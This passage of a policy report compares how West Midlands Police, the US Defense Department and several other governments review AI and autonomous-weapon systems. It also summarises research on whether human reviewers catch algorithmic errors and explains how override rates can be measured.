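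The study is limited because Oswald, who led it, chaired the committee it examined, and another of the researchers was a member. Colleagues without direct links to the committee selected the committee and Lab interviewees and analysed their interviews, but one of the two members helped to collect data and the other did much of the writing. Most of the community representatives came from advocacy groups, and the researchers could observe only a few tools. The report's criticism of the committee's record-keeping and communication makes it more credible than a simple endorsement. Still, the changes to the offender model are better evidence of influence than the interviewees' general impressions, because outsiders can check the changes against the published papers.

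### The committee under a new name

The committee now operates as the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. It was active in 2024–25, according to the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. Its terms of reference changed that year to clarify its remit and strengthen its independence.

The panel reviewed an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number. Members worried that callers wouldn't know they were talking to a machine, and that it might fail people who had language difficulties or needed emergency help. The force redesigned the chatbot to tell callers what it was and to let them speak to a person instead, and has since put it into operation. The panel's advice led to more human involvement in this case, although the account comes from the panel's own report to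 the commissioner's governance board.

The panel also considered an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in stalking or harassment cases will commit or suffer serious harm. Members worried that it might wrongly identify many people and miss others, and asked to see it again after further development.

### What publication adds

Outsiders can read the minutes, whereas the central committee in New South Wales doesn't publish its advice. A journalist can see that members asked in 2019 whether officers would defer to a model, find the evaluation from 2022, and ask the force what it did about training. The elected commissioner can't easily claim that nobody raised the problem.

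Committee minutes also contain outsiders' objections, which a department's transparency record may lack. The benefits department could state in its record that caseworkers review every flag. If a committee had asked how many flags each caseworker reviewed in a day, readers of the minutes would see the question and whether the department answered it.

The interviews don't show how much publication itself changes decisions. Lab staff might prepare more carefully because they expect difficult questions in the meeting, whether or not anyone reads the minutes afterwards. The minutes were also an imperfect way to communicate with the force. The Lab relied on them to understand the committee's private discussion, and one interviewee said staff had occasionally misunderstood a concern because the minutes left out an important detail.

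The most useful missing information is how the force responded to the committee's advice. Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically records whether the force followed the committee's recommendations. They proposed recording how the advice affected each project and making those records public where appropriate. If the chief constable also had to publish reasons for declining advice, the arrangement would become a form of "comply or explain", and the chief constable would still make the final decision.

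## The US Department of Defense: senior approval for autonomous weapons

Before a US military service develops a weapon that can choose its own targets, three senior officials in the Department of Defense must approve it. Three must approve it again before the service fields it. By contrast, West Midlands Police can decline its ethics panel's advice and go ahead with a project. The weapon's autonomy triggers the US review, whereas in Canada a project's risk score determines who must approve it.

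The U.S. Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The Department issued the first version in 2012 and the current text in January 2023. President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June 2026. No published update had been reported by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

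### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that an operator fires at a particular aircraft is one example.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can step in and stop it.

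The service must design all of these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, this phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The briefing quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the Department's policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out.

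A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment once, before launch, and the weapon can then attack several targets. It must finish those attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Operators also need training, a display they can readily understand and a clear way to switch functions off.

This is a looser idea of human involvement than the one courts and regulators apply to a benefits caseworker, who is supposed to consider each claim. The case for it is strongest in defence against a salvo of missiles, when an operator may have only seconds to respond. It is weaker when a weapon searches a large area for a long time, because civilians may have moved in since the commander made the decision.

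### Which weapons need approval

Every autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover weapons that a service intends to use in one of four ways:

1. as a semi-autonomous weapon, with no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously
2. under an operator's supervision, to defend a base with people on it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
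3. under an operator's supervision, to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
4. to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for instance by jamming electronics

Under the last three, the weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. The directive also excludes some categories, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

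The directive applies to weapons that select targets, whether or not they use AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a Department official who expected that some autonomous weapons would not use AI. The directive therefore covers weapons that follow simple fixed rules, whereas Australian policies on AI could miss a scheme like Robodebt because it followed such rules.

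The difference between an operator selecting targets and a weapon selecting them can be small. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. But if the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a valley, the operator has selected only a type of target, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack.

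The first exemption also depends on how the service intends to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Commanders must get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that requires it. But this restriction is an instruction to users, and the weapon's software would let them ignore it.

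### From request to fielding

For a weapon that needs approval, the process has five stages:

1. The service can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group whether the weapon needs senior review, and what problems the reviewers might raise.
2. The service sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, also review it. All three must approve before formal development.
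3. The service develops and tests the weapon.
4. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve the weapon again. The third approval now comes from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.
5. The service monitors the weapon in use. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, the modified weapon must go through both reviews.

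Any one of the three officials can block a weapon by withholding approval. The reviewers have to verify different things at each point:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | The service has demonstrated that the controls, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Engagements | The design keeps to the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
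| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Correcting the weapon | Plans for testing exist | Tests have shown that staff can reprogram it quickly |
| Ethics, if the weapon uses AI | Plans exist to follow the Department's AI principles | Its use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon can still carry out its mission, rather than making failures as rare as possible. The directive gives no number for what is acceptable.

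The working group helps the officials consider interests across the Department, but doesn't approve weapons itself. Its members represent the three Under Secretaries, the Joint Chiefs, and the Department's legal, testing and AI offices. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so outside academics and human rights lawyers can't join.

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Department's second-in-command, to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate rules on testing and the law of war still apply under a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. By contrast, a civilian Chief AI Officer must recertify waivers each year.

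### Two weapons in the process

Suppose the Army wants a gun that shoots down small drones attacking a base where soldiers live. The gun finds and fires at drones on its own, because a swarm would arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. An operator watches a screen and can stop the gun.

The gun is an autonomous weapon, but it falls under the second exemption, so the three senior officials don't have to approve it. The Army still has to record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding, and the gun still needs ordinary testing and a legal review. If the Army later wanted the gun to fire at people climbing the fence, the exemption would no longer apply, because it covers only materiel targets.

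Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches a 10-by-10-kilometre area for mobile missile launchers. The drone can fly for two hours and attacks any launcher it recognises without contacting an operator. The commander has selected a type of target and an area, not a particular launcher. No exemption covers this kind of attack, so the drone needs senior review.

Before development, the Air Force would have to show how the drone would stay inside the area and stop after its two hours, and how its design reduces the risk of hitting a civilian lorry. Before fielding, it would need test results against decoys and jamming, and proof that commanders understand where the drone's recognition fails. If the officials approved the drone for open desert and the Air Force then wanted to use it in a city, it would probably need new approvals.

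The Air Force could avoid needing senior approval by having the drone send each image to an operator, who selects which launcher to attack. The drone would then be semi-autonomous. But the operator can't select a target if the enemy jams the radio link, which is one reason militaries want autonomous weapons. If the Air Force added a mode that let the drone continue alone after losing contact, it would need senior approval.

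The drone would remain exempt from senior approval even if its operator accepted every image after a glance. The general duties on training and design still apply, but no senior official has to check whether the operator has enough time to study the images.

### What the public record shows

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports this statement and the Department's reluctance to discuss reviews since then. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official told civil society groups in January 2023 that he couldn't comment on individual weapons. In June 2026 the Department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's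 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

There appears to be no public count of approvals, refusals or waivers. The 2019 statement suggests that no weapons had been approved or refused by then. The services may have had none that needed review, or they may have kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

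Congress gets more information than the public. The Department must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and report to them each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* added a duty to notify Congress of waivers.

The military has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If an enemy knew which features the drone used to recognise a launcher, it could disguise its launchers or build better decoys. Publishing yearly totals of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less. Without those totals, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers ever reject a weapon. But the totals still wouldn't show whether commanders used judgment in combat.

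### Too strict or too loose

Critics say the directive discourages the services from developing autonomous weapons. CSIS, a Washington research institute, called the review "incredibly rigorous" in 2022 and said confusion about the policy was widespread. A programme manager who doesn't know how to get approval puts the programme at less risk by keeping an operator in charge of target selection, even if an autonomous version would work better.

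When the Department issued the 2023 text, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision added a flowchart and the working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought these turned an "amorphous" process into one that officials could follow, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons.

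Human Rights Watch, which wants stricter rules, argued that the 2023 directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation of autonomous weapons systems" and asked for more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive requires the services to document their exemptions, but the working group advises on them only when asked. A service could therefore exempt its own weapon by mistake without any of the three officials noticing.

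CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Department should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current definitions, a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous when software finds targets, ranks them and presents them to an operator.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, which is stricter than the directive requires, so the Department could change it without breaking the directive. The statement appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report that also describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor it.

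Some limits now also come from AI suppliers. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive said frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, which would leave its own reviewers to decide whether the models are reliable enough.

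In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, which gives some evidence about the quality of the information those reviewers might receive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that any autonomous weapon has failed its review. But before a weapon that uses AI can be fielded, it must have a monitoring regime and be consistent with the Department's AI principles, and projects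 like these would struggle to show either.

### Binding approval inside one chain of command

The senior reviewers are outside the service that wants the weapon, but they work for the same Secretary of Defense. They can see secret test results and stop a weapon before anyone uses it. Treasury Board approval in Canada also comes from within the government, but unlike a person in the drone's search area, a Canadian claimant can challenge a decision afterwards.

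This arrangement depends on senior officials being willing to slow down people who want a weapon quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has instead pushed for speed. In mid-2026 he put uncrewed and autonomous systems under an office that reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Deputy Secretary now supervises the office responsible for fielding these systems and also decides whether to waive their review. A senior official has to weigh military urgency against the risks, but the Deputy Secretary now has a more direct stake in fielding the systems quickly.

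Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It is meant to have powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive applies across the Department, but makes the service secretaries, Special Operations Command and the heads of defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. An update would need to clarify who submits weapons that the new command develops.

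Reviews of exempt weapons are also under pressure to move quickly. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat delay as a risk when they review counter-drone systems, and to complete legal reviews of these systems within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. This almost reverses "comply or explain", because the reviewer must justify a refusal. The Army's base-defence gun would be exempt from senior review, so these faster checks would be most of the scrutiny it received.

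In June 2026 Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would write requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into law, so that the Department could no longer drop them by rewriting its own directive. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how a revised directive might affect the risk of friendly fire.

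### The 2024 framework for other national security AI

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but the military and intelligence agencies also use AI for tasks such as surveillance and intelligence analysis. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for these uses alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework banned some uses and required safeguards for high-impact ones, including risk assessment, testing, operator training and human oversight. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard, much as in civilian agencies.

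The framework almost certainly no longer applies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", although it doesn't name the framework. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC objects in its analysis, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), that it gives agencies little information on how to do this.

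The memorandum also ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, as consistent as appropriate with OMB's rules for civilian agencies. If the new policy follows those rules closely, agencies will again be able to waive safeguards without the outside approvals required for autonomous weapons.

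## What human reviewers achieve, and who can check

Each government described so far relies on people at some point to limit the harm an AI system can do. A caseworker's check protects claimants only if the caseworker notices when the system is wrong, and studies of people working with AI advice have had mixed and often discouraging results. The bodies that review systems before launch rarely have the data to tell whether the check works.

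### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14, including Canada's directive, emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

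Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them:

- A rule against solely automated decisions can be satisfied by an official who approves everything.
- Officials with real discretion often override the wrong outputs. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
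- The usual ways to make review meaningful can backfire. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

He traces part of the problem to the reason agencies buy these systems. If the benefits department adopts its flagging system because the system predicts better than caseworkers do, the department is asking those same caseworkers to judge when the system is wrong. That can be harder than deciding the claim from scratch.

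The second flaw is that a human check makes a poor system look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system should answer for the arrest. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't fully satisfy him, because a system could be accurate and still violate people's rights.

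He proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and the human check before using them in high-stakes decisions:

1. The agency asks whether the use should be banned outright. Green would ban police facial recognition.
2. It considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The benefits department might let a well-tested system compare declared income with payroll records, but leave hardship claims to caseworkers.
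3. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency tests the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It also plans how to monitor the check after launch.
4. It publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve the system before the agency can use it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

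None of the policies Green reviewed required the third step. Of the designs described so far, the Pentagon's review before fielding comes closest to requiring it. The New South Wales guidance on AI agents only suggests such a test.

### How much of the argument survives

Some reviewers catch errors. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a tool that scores reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. A caseworker who can read a claimant's payslips may also have solid evidence to check a flag against, while a police officer comparing two blurry images of faces may not.

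How a check is arranged also matters, since people can make better use of an algorithm if they have to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Green accepts that nobody knows how far such measures could improve oversight. The poor results so far are therefore stronger evidence against the checks researchers have studied than against all possible checks.

There are reasons to involve an official besides catching errors. A statute may require a person to decide, and a claimant may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond. These reasons justify keeping the caseworker, but the department still needs evidence that the caseworker catches wrong flags before it counts the review as a safeguard against them.

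Green's approval process would also be slow. An experiment and a public review for each of the roughly 430 high-impact uses in US civilian agencies would take years of staff time, and agencies would keep making mistakes with their existing methods in the meantime. An elected council may also not be able to judge an experiment well. These are stronger objections to a separate democratic review of every system than to requiring evidence. A department that can't show that its caseworkers catch errors shouldn't get credit in its risk rating for having them check decisions.

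### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results, which the centre announced in January 2025. A shorter account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives more detail on the method.

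The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version took them into account and favoured men and Germans.

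In the summer of 2023, researchers had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate.

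| Group | Average result of participants' choices | Result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | |
| Banking, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Banking, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Human resources, no AI | 59.1 sums solved | |
| Human resources, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Human resources, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Participants without AI did no better than chance, and AI advice didn't improve results. Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

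The AI still affected who was chosen. Without it, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man, and applicants from the other country were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen than those from the professional's own country. The generic AI turned the small preference for women into a bias against them, most clearly among male participants, and led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap, but Germans who used it still favoured German applicants.

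Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed more algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, than automation bias. This didn't make them good overseers, because they ignored most of the useful advice and still absorbed some of the generic AI's discrimination.

Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it, and participants rated the two versions as equally fair. A department that asked its caseworkers how carefully they check flags could therefore get sincere but wrong answers, so it would need records of what they did.

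The experiment is a limited guide to government. The participants worked in private firms, and the stakes were a few euros. The task was unfamiliar, and nobody told them whether their choices had turned out well. The researchers didn't test the AI on a separate set of applicants, so the benefit of following it may be overstated. An experienced benefits officer with a full case file might do better, or worse if they had a long queue of claims.

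### Errors in both directions

Green explains that automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a caseworker refuses a flagged claim even though the payslips show that the claimant is entitled to the money. In an error of omission, the caseworker misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, so reviewing only flagged claims can't correct this kind of error.

According to the EDPS, people may defer to a complex system because they feel unqualified to question it, or because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it turns out to be right. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

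People's choices also mirrored an AI's bias in a University of Washington experiment, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The Joint Research Centre had asked its participants about their own preferences before showing them any advice, which might partly explain why they resisted it more. Neither experiment tested public officials.

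The evidence on officials comes from other work, most of it older, and is mixed. Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend. The EDPS presents this as automation bias, though frequent agreement alone doesn't prove it. According to Green, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Offender managers in the West Midlands, by contrast, made little use of their model's predictions.

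Officials may also trust AI selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. A caseworker who already suspects seasonal workers of hiding income may be convinced by a wrong flag on a seasonal worker's claim but look more closely at one on an office worker's claim. A central body therefore can't assume that reviewers in a new system will trust it too much or too little, so someone has to measure what they do.

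### What an override rate shows

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reverse. Suppose the benefits system flags 10,000 claims for refusal, 500 of them wrongly, and caseworkers override 200 of the 10,000 flags, a rate of 2%. Even if all 200 overrides are correct, 300 people lose benefits they should receive.

The result gets worse if some of the overrides are mistaken:

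| Correct overrides out of 200 | Wrong flags that pass | Correct flags reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 150 | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 450 | 150 | 600 |

Without caseworkers, the total would be 500 errors. Their review reduces it only if more than half of their overrides are correct. A wrongful refusal can be more serious than a mistaken payment because it can leave someone without rent money. A department might reasonably accept some extra mistaken payments to prevent wrongful refusals, but it should know it is making this trade.

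Like the share of flags that caseworkers accept, the override rate means little without the number of wrong flags. To interpret it, the department needs three other measures:

- **Accuracy of overrides and acceptances.** Someone outside the team re-examines a random sample of both. In the best case above, 300 of the 9,800 accepted flags are wrong. A sample of 500 accepted flags would contain about 15 of them, but a sample of 50 would have roughly a one in five chance of containing none and making the check look perfect.
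- **Time per case.** If reading the payroll records takes ten minutes, 10,000 claims need almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. If the log shows an average of one minute, caseworkers can't be reading the records. A long time is less informative, because the caseworker may simply have had the file open.
- **Results on planted errors.** If caseworkers catch 40 of 100 false cases mixed into the ordinary queue, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. The test can't reveal how they handle errors that nobody thought to plant.

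### The reviewer's blind spot

Before launch, a central body mainly sees a design on paper. The benefits department can write that trained caseworkers will review every flag, and the central body can ask about their authority, their workload and what appears on their screens. It can also compare the planned hours with the number of claims. But it can't check how often caseworkers override the system, because none has used it yet. The ethics committee in the West Midlands feared that officers would defer to the offender model, and only a trial gave signs of the opposite problem.

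After launch, the agency holds the case logs, staffing figures and appeal results. But it knows how accurate overrides are and how reviewers perform on planted errors only if somebody pays to measure them. Revenue NSW, for instance, had no accuracy target for the tool that takes vulnerable people out of its garnishee process. An agency also has reasons not to look for mistakes. If the benefits department discovers 300 wrongful refusals, it has to pay those claimants and explain the mistake to its minister.

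Appeals can't show the full extent of the problem either. If only one in ten of the 300 people appealed, the department's appeal figures would leave out the other 270, and it might regard the 30 cases it saw as ordinary mistakes.

A central body that approves or advises on a system once, before launch, therefore uses its authority when the evidence is weakest. To judge the human check, it needs a way to return to the system later. A realistic arrangement for a high-stakes system could look like this:

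| When | What the agency supplies | What the central body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Trial results for caseworkers alone, the system alone and both together; expected claims per caseworker | Require a trial, or limit the launch to one region |
| Monthly for the first six months | Override rate, time per case and results on planted errors | Question staff and require changes to the check |
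| Every three months after that | The same figures, plus re-examined samples broken down by group of claimant | Choose the sample itself and obtain the case files |
| After a major change or serious incident | A new trial, or an account of the errors and who was affected | Suspend refusals until the agency fixes the problem |

The breakdown by group matters because a good average can hide selective checking. Green similarly wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities. The central body should choose the sample because a department that picks its own cases could leave out the rushed ones, even unintentionally. The power to suspend refusals matters most if the department disputes the findings while people are losing money.

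EU regulators will come closest to having these powers once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, but the Act doesn't expressly require agencies to produce the most useful figures. OMB can ask US agencies for evidence that they follow its practices, but an agency that has never tested its reviewers with planted errors will have no test results to send.

The schedule would be too demanding to apply to every AI tool, and a small committee couldn't study quarterly figures from hundreds of systems. The committee could ask each agency to set a minimum catch rate before launch and concentrate on systems that fall below it.

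The figures should also go back to the caseworkers. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving people who use AI advice data on their own performance. A caseworker who learns that she misses wrong flags on seasonal workers can start checking when their payroll records arrived. But if managers gave her a target of overriding 5% of flags, she could meet it by overriding flags at random.

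## Advisory and binding review compared

If a central body discovers that caseworkers are approving refusals without reading the claims, it can only warn the department if its powers are advisory, but it can make the department stop if they are binding. The table shows who holds each of the five powers in the seven designs, leaving out most exceptions. The EU row includes AI Act rules that apply from December 2027, and the Department of Defense row covers only autonomous weapons.

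| Design | Sets the default human role | Rates the risk | Approves launch | Grants waivers | Checks afterwards | Publishes advice or reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Treasury Board, by risk level | Department, with a central questionnaire | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | Central architecture board | Department; Secretariat oversees compliance | Peer review or a summary from Level II |
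| US civilian agencies | Agency, within OMB's minimum practices | Agency | Agency | Agency's Chief AI Officer | Agency; OMB can ask for evidence | Summaries of reasons for waivers and some classifications |
| New South Wales | Agency | Agency's answers, scored automatically | Agency, after committee advice if the risk is high or critical | No fixed human role to waive | Agency; state auditors | No advice published |
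| Australian Government | Agency | Agency | Agency, sometimes after committee advice | No fixed human role to waive | Agency; committee advises after serious incidents | Meeting communiqués promised, but not advice |
| European Union | Legislation, with details left to provider and deployer | Legislation lists high-risk areas; provider can document an exemption | Agency, except for some biometric searches | EU or national law sets exceptions | Regulators, who can order a stop | No general duty to publish advice |
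| United Kingdom | Department, within data protection law | Department | Department | Ministers can redefine meaningful involvement by regulation | Department; ICO enforces data protection law | Record of each important tool |
| US Department of Defense | Department-wide directive, which commanders apply | No score; the service decides whether an exemption applies | Three senior officials, twice | Deputy Secretary | Service; weapons that change substantially return for review | Reports to Congress, almost nothing to the public |

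In most of these designs, the agency that wants a system largely decides which rules apply by scoring the system's risk, classifying it or claiming an exemption. An agency needs outside approval in advance only for Level IV systems in Canada, some biometric searches in the EU, and autonomous weapons that have no exemption.

### One benefits system under four designs

Suppose the benefits department wants its flagging system to send out refusals automatically, with caseworkers looking only at appeals. Whether an official must make each refusal would depend on a different person or body in each of these places:

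- In Canada, the Treasury Board's rule decides, but the department's own answers determine how it applies. At 52% on the questionnaire, a caseworker must make every refusal. At 44%, the system can refuse claims by itself. Keeping a caseworker would not take the system outside the directive, because the Government of Canada applies it even when an officer makes the final decision.
- In a US civilian agency, the department decides. If nobody reads the claims, the department can hardly deny that the AI is a principal basis for refusing them, so OMB's minimum practices apply. But those practices require only "suitable" oversight, and the department could choose a supervisor with a stop button. Keeping the caseworker would actually give it a better argument for avoiding the practices altogether.
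- In New South Wales, the department also decides, but probably after hearing from the AI Review Committee. The committee could advise that a caseworker make every refusal, and the department could decline. It would still need the legal power to let software refuse claims.
- In an EU country, the national parliament normally decides first. Without a law that allows automatic refusals, the GDPR requires someone to be meaningfully involved in each one. If parliament has passed such a law with suitable safeguards, the department can automate. A regulator can later find that the human involvement was only a token, and from December 2027 it can also enforce the AI Act's oversight rules.

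No outside body in any of the four countries would examine this system before launch and make a binding decision about the caseworker. If the system turned out to be wrongly refusing people, only the EU country would have a regulator with clear power under its AI rules to order the department to stop.

### The White House's review of agency rules

Few public-sector AI systems have gone through binding review, so its drawbacks are easier to see in older review systems. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, reviews significant rules before federal agencies issue them. An agency generally has to wait until the review ends, and OIRA can return a rule for more work.

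OIRA normally has 90 days to complete a review. Its reviews took 51 days on average from 1994 to 2011, according to a draft statement by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2013), a federal body that recommends improvements to government procedure. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Nearly two dozen of the reviews OIRA completed in 2013 had taken more than a year.

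The real delays may have been longer than recorded. Copeland (2013), in *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, investigated them for ACUS by interviewing agency staff. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) reports that OIRA sometimes asked to see rules informally before agencies submitted them, and this time didn't count towards the 90 days. There was also some evidence that OIRA recorded rules as "received" later than agencies had sent them.

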